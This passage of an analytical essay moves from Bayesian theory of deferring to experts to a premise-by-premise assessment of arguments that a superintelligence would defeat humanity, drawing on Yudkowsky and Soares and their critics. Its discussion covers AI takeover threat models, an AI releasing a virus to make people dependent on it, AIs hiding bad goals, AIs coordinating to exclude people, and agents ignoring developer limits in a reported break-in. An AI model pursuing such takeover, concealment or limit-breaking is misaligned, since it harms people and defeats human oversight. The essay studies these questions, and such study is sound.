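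Ruth doesn't satisfy Reflection. If she learned that the expert opinion gives A 90%, she would become certain of A, because she thinks that opinion occurs only when she has A. A popular repair requires instead that she adopt the probabilities the expert would have after learning that their own opinion was the expert opinion. Dorst and colleagues show that this requirement is too weak. Ruth could meet it and so count as deferring to someone who always gives 80% to the wrong disease, even though she would lose 1 every time she let that person choose between the two treatments.

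They also found a condition that is exactly equivalent to Value. Write E(X) for the expert's estimate of some quantity X, such as the value of a painting. The novice *totally trusts* the expert if, for every quantity X and every number t,

E_π(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t.

If the novice learns that the expert's estimate is at least t, the novice's estimate must then be at least t. This is the same kind of condition as a logical inductor's self-trust, but it is exact and applies to any quantity.

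To see why Value requires total trust, suppose Ruth thinks that paintings the expert values at £1,000 or more are worth only £900 on average. Somebody offers her either a painting or £999 in cash. If we ignore valuations between £999 and £1,000, the expert would take the painting whenever she valued it at £1,000 or more, and the cash otherwise. Ruth would expect to do better by taking the cash than by letting the expert choose. A longer argument shows that if total trust holds, there is no decision in which Ruth would expect to do better by choosing for herself.

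Trusting the expert about every true-or-false claim isn't enough. Dorst and colleagues give an example with three possible situations and a bet that wins 29 in the first, loses 3 in the second and loses 13 in the third.

| Whose probabilities | Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Situation 3 | Expected value of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The novice | 17% | 56% | 27% | −0.26 |
| The expert in situation 1 | 45% | 10% | 45% | 6.9 |
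| The expert in situation 2 | 15% | 70% | 15% | 0.3 |
| The expert in situation 3 | 30% | 10% | 60% | 0.6 |

Whenever this novice learns that the expert gives a claim at least a certain probability, the novice gives it at least that probability too. But the expert would accept the bet in all three situations, and the novice expects to lose on it. The problem shows up only under a condition that covers quantities, such as the payoff of the bet.

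Total trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as one's own, on any reasonable measure of accuracy. This standard is too demanding for most advisers. People trust a weather forecaster about tomorrow's rain but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas, so Dorst and colleagues also consider trust limited to particular questions.

The theorem assumes that the expert chooses by the novice's values and contributes only her own probabilities. A successor with different values could satisfy every condition the theorem places on its beliefs and still choose badly for its parent. The theorem also takes the novice's opinion of the expert as given, so Ruth could not use it to discover that she totally trusts a quack.

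### How a novice can recognise an expert

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) how a novice can choose between two supposed experts who disagree. The novice can listen to their arguments, find out how many other experts agree with each, look at their qualifications, consider whether they have a stake in the answer, and examine their track records.

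Much of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A novice who can't follow the arguments may notice only that one expert has a reply to everything, which may show skill at debate rather than knowledge of the subject. If a guru's followers believe whatever he says, their agreement is no further evidence that he is right, however many of them there are. Qualifications help only if the people who award them can recognise ability.

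Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence. But someone who can't judge an expert's present claims may be unable to judge the past ones either. Goldman answered that a claim a novice can't judge when it is made can become easy to check later. A novice can't work out the date of the next solar eclipse in Santa Fe, but anyone there on the predicted day can look up and see whether it happens.

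One success of this kind can be very strong evidence. A given place sees a total solar eclipse about once in 375 years, so a day named at random has about a 1 in 137,000 chance of being right. Suppose Ruth thinks there is only a 1% chance that a stranger can predict eclipses reliably, and otherwise expects him to guess at random. If he correctly predicts the day of a total eclipse in her town, she should become about 99.9% sure of his ability. But he may have copied the date from an almanac, so his success is good evidence that somebody can predict eclipses, though not necessarily him.

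The same method works for results that are hard to produce but easy to check. A homeowner who can't mend a boiler can tell whether the house is warm, just as Amin's gate can check a proof that it couldn't have found. Both checks depend on having the right criteria for a good result. A homeowner who checks only whether the house is warm could miss a carbon monoxide leak from the boiler.

An adviser's track record is less informative when success is common or when a novice sees only the winners. Most people recover from a cold whatever their doctor prescribes. If 1,024 advisers each toss a fair coin every year to predict whether share prices will rise or fall, on average one of them will be right ten years running, and a novice may hear only from that one. Even if the novice had picked the adviser before seeing any results, ten successes would be too few to rule out frequent failure.

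A better adviser can also have a worse record because she takes harder cases. Suppose one surgeon succeeds in 90% of easy operations and 60% of hard ones, while another succeeds in 85% and 50%. If 80% of the first surgeon's operations are hard but only 10% of the second's are, their overall success rates are 66% and about 82%. A novice who compares these overall rates will choose the worse surgeon. To avoid this mistake, the novice has to know which cases are hard, and judging that may itself require expertise.

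Some advice can't be checked before it has to be acted on. Someone choosing between two advisers on where to store nuclear waste for ten thousand years can compare their past ten-year predictions about groundwater, but has to assume that the same skill extends to the longer period. An adviser who wants to mislead them also has a reason to be right about everything they can check, and to save the bad advice for a decision like this one.

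## The inference in arguments about superintelligence

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares forecast that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, it will kill everybody. They are confident of this result but don't claim to know the steps. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes loss of control as the one "easy call" in the book, while Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes Yudkowsky and Soares as calling the AI's angle of attack "a hard call". AISafety.info's *AI can win a conflict against us* compares a conflict with AI to a chess game against Magnus Carlsen, whose exact moves nobody can predict.

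The inference has four premises.

1. The superintelligence is far more able than its opponents at whatever decides the conflict.
2. Its goal conflicts with theirs.
3. The conflict leaves enough room for skill to decide who wins.
4. The superintelligence has enough resources to start from.
5. So it will very probably win, although nobody can say how.

All four premises are needed, and together they make the conclusion likely but not certain. Each of these examples lacks one. KataGo was far better at Go in general than the program that beat it, but not when playing against that program. A father trying to lose to his six-year-old has no conflicting goal. Skill doesn't help anyone win a fair lottery. Stockfish lost to a club player when it played without its queen.

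What counts as "far" and what counts as "enough" depend on each other, as a rough calculation with chess ratings can show. Suppose the AI leads people by g rating points, only a share r of that lead affects the result, and its lack of resources takes away h points. Its effective lead is then rg − h, which Elo's formula converts into an expected score.

| Lead (g) | Share that counts (r) | Handicap (h) | Expected score |
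|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 800 | 1 | 600 | 0.76 |
| 800 | 0.5 | 600 | 0.24 |
| 3,000 | 0.5 | 600 | 0.99 |

Nobody can measure these numbers for a real conflict, and even in chess the same handicap hurts some players more than others. But several objections may together make the AI the underdog even if each alone leaves it the favourite, and a large enough lead may overcome them all unless r is zero.

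### What chess supports

Chess gives good support for the step from the premises to the conclusion. When a much better player wants to win a game of skill and starts with equal pieces, we can be nearly sure of the result without knowing the moves. So the objection "You can't say how it would win" does not by itself refute the forecast.

Chess also shows that ability can far exceed the best human level, at least in one domain. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an imagined match in which all the world's grandmasters work together on one move a day against AlphaZero. Its author would bet their life savings that AlphaZero would win a hundred games before the grandmasters won one.

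Chess can't show that an AI will have a similar lead in science, politics or war. It also can't support the other three premises, because the rules of chess guarantee them: the players have opposite goals, the game has no element of chance, and both sides start with the same pieces. Outside chess, each of these premises needs its own evidence.

How much evidence the first premise needs depends on how we define superintelligence. According to *The IABIED statement is not literally true*, which disputes the book's central claim as worded, the book defines it as a mind that far outdoes every human at "almost every sort of steering and prediction task". Such an AI would be more able than any one person, but its opponents would include governments and companies with computers of their own. The post also quotes an essay from Yudkowsky and Soares's institute that defines superintelligence as surpassing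 humans in all capacities, including military ones. That comes close to making victory part of the definition, so the dispute becomes whether anyone will build such a system.

### Doubts about higher levels of ability

Some people doubt that anything could be much more intelligent than a clever human. Yudkowsky answered them in 2025 with a story, *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*. Mr Humman, who plays chess in a small town, thinks he has learned all of the game's important ideas and so belongs to its top tier, where nobody is really better than anybody else. He gives himself a 40% chance against a visiting International Master. A young woman called Tessa points out that he would need a rating of about 2330 for that. She offers him three-to-one odds, which should appeal strongly to someone with a 40% chance, but he won't bet. He loses and blames luck, although the master was playing two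 other people and editing an essay at the same time.

Humman objects that no single number can describe a player, since people are good at different things. Tessa agrees that people's strengths differ, but says that if we compared the moves two unequal players would make in every position, most of the differences would favour the same player, which is why ratings predict results. When Humman later says that intelligence isn't a single line either, Tessa replies that such an argument would also prove that a person is no smarter than a squirrel. He answers that language and abstract thought have put people in the top tier of intelligence. She points out that a human brain runs on twenty watts and that the width of a woman's hips limits its size, whereas a machine could be as big as a building.

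The story is a good reply to anyone who thinks ability can't be compared, or that people have already reached its limit. It isn't evidence of how large the gap in ability between AI and people will be, or of how much advantage such a gap gives outside chess. Humman's view is also easier to rebut than those of most critics of the book, who expect AI to surpass people at many things.

Another doubt is that AI systems often fail at things people find easy. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* uses Stockfish's trouble with fortresses to argue that an agent can dominate without being better at everything. It also argues that an AI could probably take over the world even if people still beat it at ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles. This is plausible unless people can steer the conflict towards something the AI does badly, as Pelrine did with KataGo.

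### People with AI advisers

In *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a 2025 review of the book in Understanding AI, the journalist Timothy Lee points out that anyone can have an even chance against a chess program by running their own copy and playing the moves it recommends. He therefore thinks we should compare the best AI with people advised by the second-best AI. He expects the first superhuman AI to be only slightly smarter than the smartest people, and rival companies to catch up within months. If one copy of a system turned against people, they could probably defend themselves with another copy that they had given different goals.

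Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) makes a similar complaint about a well-known scenario in which AI kills everyone. The scenario assumes that technology will soon give people powers far beyond today's, so Buterin asks what happens if both sides have them.

These replies to the forecast assume that the advisers are on our side. We can rely on a copied chess program to try to win, but AI systems trained by similar methods might all learn the same unwanted goal. Suppose each of five systems has a 10% chance of learning one. The chance that all five do is 1 in 100,000 if the failures are independent, but 10% if they share a single cause. A commenter under *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* thinks it may be acceptable for weaker AIs to have bad goals, as long as the most powerful ones don't.

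People could also lose power without any single AI winning. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Beren (2026) thinks that many AIs might reach a fairly stable balance in which they compete and cooperate. If they could make agreements with one another more easily than with people, that balance might exclude people.

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, make the most developed argument that AI tools would close the gap. They distinguish short-term AI, which produces work people can judge when it is finished (such as a program or a bridge design), from long-term AI, which pursues a strategy for years. Accepting for the sake of argument that long-term AI is possible, they imagine a competition between a firm run entirely by AI and a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers. Both firms have excellent engineers, so the AI-run firm can win only with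 a better strategy.

An AI adviser can explain how its proposal would improve something measurable, such as market share, but an AI chief executive might follow a plan whose shortest explanation is a huge tree of moves and replies. People who accept only advice they can understand have to do without such plans, which Barak and Edelman think would be a small loss. If they are wrong, the human chief executive is like a chess player who overrules the program whenever he can't follow its reasoning. In Yudkowsky's story, Humman offers to team up with the master, who can't think of anything Humman would contribute.

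### Conflict without a fight

Goals can conflict without being opposites. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes could satisfy both people, but they will probably compete for energy if there isn't enough for both projects.

Even then, fighting uses up resources, so both sides may prefer a deal. Suppose they are competing for 100 units of resources, the AI has a 99% chance of winning everything in a fight, and fighting uses up 5 units for each side. A fight is then worth 94 units to the AI on average, so it should accept any deal that gives it more. People could keep up to 6 units, which might be plenty to live on. If the AI could fight without using up any resources, people could keep at most one unit.

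The deal would also have to last, and an AI that grew stronger after signing it might come to gain more by fighting than by keeping it. AISafety.info suggests that a weak AI might obey people, one of about equal power might trade with them, and a much stronger one might try to seize control. Being sure that an AI would win a fight is therefore not enough to predict that it would start one.

### Room for skill

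Barak and Edelman think better planning has diminishing returns because the decisions of many people make the distant future chaotic. Beyond some point, they argue, even the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. They cite data on Swedish men who took the army's entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average and chief executives of large firms about 0.85, but the executives earned three times as much. This is weak evidence, since pay is a poor measure of strategic skill. We also can't infer much about far larger gaps from groups that differ by a third of a standard deviation.

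When they wrote, reinforcement learning had had little success outside games. As one would expect from their argument, its biggest gains since then have been in mathematics and programming, where finished work is easy to check.

An agent may not need a distant plan to win, because it can watch what happens and adjust, as a thermostat does. Barak and Edelman expect AI to become better than people at hacking and engineering, and both would be useful in a conflict. They answer that people will have the same tools and could use them to prove that important software is secure. If the proofs covered every way to break in, a better hacker would have no advantage, just as a better player has none at noughts and crosses.

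Timothy Lee objects that chess has perfect information and simple rules, so a program can look many moves ahead, while generals are constantly surprised. He also sees a tension in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They say that nobody, however clever, could have predicted the peacock's tail from natural selection, yet they guess that a superintelligence could "crack the secrets of DNA" within a week. Lee suspects that no mind will ever fully understand or control systems as complex as living things and societies.

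Designing something that works is a different task from predicting what evolution will produce, because a designer can choose parts she understands. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that evolution has left many good designs untried because it works by small changes that must each be useful. For example, the nerve from a giraffe's brain to its throat takes a route of about fifteen feet, down the neck and back up. Such cases show that better designs exist, but they don't show how fast anyone could find them.

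Complexity can make plans fail, but it also gives a capable agent more options. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* emphasises that superhuman chess looks familiar to humans. AlphaZero mostly rediscovered human openings, and it lost 24 of 1,200 games to Stockfish. A commenter replies that we should look at the trend from noughts and crosses to chess to Go, because the lesson changes as the range of strategies grows. Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* (2025) describes a chimpanzee in a tree that feels safe from people because it can't imagine ladders or helicopters. Helicopters obey the laws of physics, so the chimpanzee could be wrong about its safety even if it understood every limit it knows correctly.

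### Waiting for experiments

Lee argues that even the smartest people need slow experiments to find out whether their ideas work. Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of this in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another page of the supplement. They imagine a three-hour shopping trip with two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast cuts the trip only to 1.2 hours, because choosing the groceries still takes an hour. In general, if a share f of a job becomes k times faster, the whole job becomes

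1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

times faster. Suppose a new technology needs ten years of thinking and five years of experiments. An AI that thinks 10,000 times as fast as people, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider likely, would finish the thinking in about nine hours. The whole project would still take five years, so it would be only three times faster. To finish in a month, the AI would have to make the experiments sixty times faster too.

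Yudkowsky and Soares think clever agents can save much of this time. They can learn more from existing data, run many tests at once, or build a device that works whichever theory is true. One of their examples is the Human Genome Project, which took thirteen years instead of fifteen. It finished only two years early, but researchers did most of the mapping in the last two years with better methods.

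They also argue that good reasoners could tell that Einstein's general relativity was right before astronomers measured the bending of starlight in 1919, since it already explained Mercury's orbit. But Einstein's first prediction of the bending, in 1911, was half the correct figure. He corrected it in 1915 by developing the theory further, before anyone had measured the effect. His example shows how much someone can work out by thinking, but an AI that had acted on the 1911 figure would have been wrong.

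A delay helps if people notice the danger and use the time, or if their own AI systems catch up. Delay alone doesn't save anyone, because a patient AI could wait.

### Starting with less

Chess players start with equal material, but Lee says a rogue AI would start with far less than governments and large companies, which won't want to give up their power. He also points out that Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and Alan Turing helped the Allies win the Second World War without gaining much political power. Their ideas were useful only because governments could mobilise vast resources. But these scientists were not trying to overthrow their governments, so their case is poor evidence about an agent that would try.

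The Effective Altruism Forum post estimates from piece values that AlphaZero's rating would fall from about 3500 to 1500 without its queen, so a grandmaster should beat it easily. Programs trained for odds games do much better than that. Leela, for example, plays blitz without a queen at close to international master strength. The estimate was probably right that a grandmaster would win but wrong about how easily.

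Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI systems no smarter than people could defeat humanity if they came to rival it in numbers and resources. Software is easy to copy, so their numbers could grow as fast as they gained access to computers. They would also need electricity, and a reader of Lee's review asks whether existing supplies would be enough or the AI would have to spend a decade getting permission for new power stations. An AI that people had already put in charge of factories and bank accounts would start with far more resources than one that had to escape from a laboratory.

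### Testing a forecast that has no mechanism

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* criticizes the book for making an extraordinary claim and supporting it with thought experiments instead of evidence. Part of the problem is that a forecast with no mechanism is hard to refute. If a critic shows that one plan would fail, the forecaster can always say that a superintelligence would find a better one.

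We can predict that Kasparov will beat a beginner without knowing how, because he has a long record of winning and we know that chess games can be won. There is no record of superintelligences fighting humanity, so it is fair to ask for some other reason to think that one could win, such as a concrete plan. Demanding the plan the AI would actually use is unreasonable, because anyone who could reliably supply it would be as good a strategist as the AI.

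In the book's story, as The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* describes it, an AI releases a virus that seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, knowing that people will turn to the AI for cures. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that they aren't predicting this particular scenario, but it can still set a minimum for the AI's chance of winning. If the plan would work 30% of the time, an AI that could find it and carry it out would have at least a 30% chance, and a higher one if it knew a better plan.

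The minimum may be lower than it looks, because a plan with ten steps that each have an 80% chance of working will succeed only about 11% of the time. But once somebody has written the steps down, specialists can check them. A virologist can say whether a mild virus could cause so many cancers, but she has nothing to check in "some method we haven't thought of".

If specialists look for a workable plan and don't find one, how much that should count against the forecast depends on how likely they were to find a plan if one existed. Suppose a predictor thinks there is a 50% chance that such a plan exists. If specialists would have found an existing plan 80% of the time, their failure should lower his probability to 17%. If they would have found it only 10% of the time, his probability should fall only to 47%. As in the second case, the chimpanzee's failure to think of a way up the tree was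 very weak evidence that there wasn't one.

Physical limits can also support a forecast when the method is unknown. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say it is difficult to name the technologies a superintelligence would develop but easier to predict that they would come close to what physics allows. Their example is the physicist Richard Feynman, who calculated in 1959 that all the books in the world could fit in a cube a two-hundredth of an inch wide, at a hundred atoms per bit. He knew that DNA stores information even more compactly, so he didn't need to know how engineers would do it. By their figures, a modern memory card is still about 6,000 times less dense than his cube. Feynman's calculation was a good guide to the direction of progress but not to its timing.

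Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* proposes a way to make such forecasts more precise. Researchers would choose a specific technology, state their assumptions about how many AI workers there are and what they can do, and estimate how long those workers would need to develop it. Critics could then dispute the estimate without knowing how an AI would use the technology in a conflict.

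People can also look for evidence about each premise before any conflict happens.

| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Far more able | AI systems acting alone beat people who have slightly weaker AI tools | People with such tools keep up |
| Conflicting goals | Systems work against their developers when supervision is weak | Goals learned in training carry over reliably to new situations |
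| Room for skill | More able systems keep getting better results in business, war games and laboratories | Results level off while ability keeps rising |
| Enough resources | Systems gain money and computing power despite resistance | Owners and officials easily stop them |

Researchers could run a small version of Barak and Edelman's competition, for example with online shops. The Hugging Face break-in is some evidence about goals, because the agents ignored limits that their developers would have wanted them to respect. It is much weaker evidence that AI agents could defeat people who were ready for them. No AI has taken over the world so far, but this is little evidence either way, because the forecast is about systems more capable than today's.

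Anyone who uses such evidence has to let it count in both directions. If H is the forecast and E is a possible observation, the laws of probability require that

P(H) = P(E) P(H | E) + P(not E) P(H | not E).

Suppose a forecaster gives H a probability of 50% and thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI will misbehave in a certain test. If misbehaviour would raise his probability to 80%, good behaviour must lower it to about 47%. He can reasonably treat good behaviour as only weak evidence against H, since an AI with bad goals might hide them. But he can't count misbehaviour as evidence for H and good behaviour as no evidence against it.
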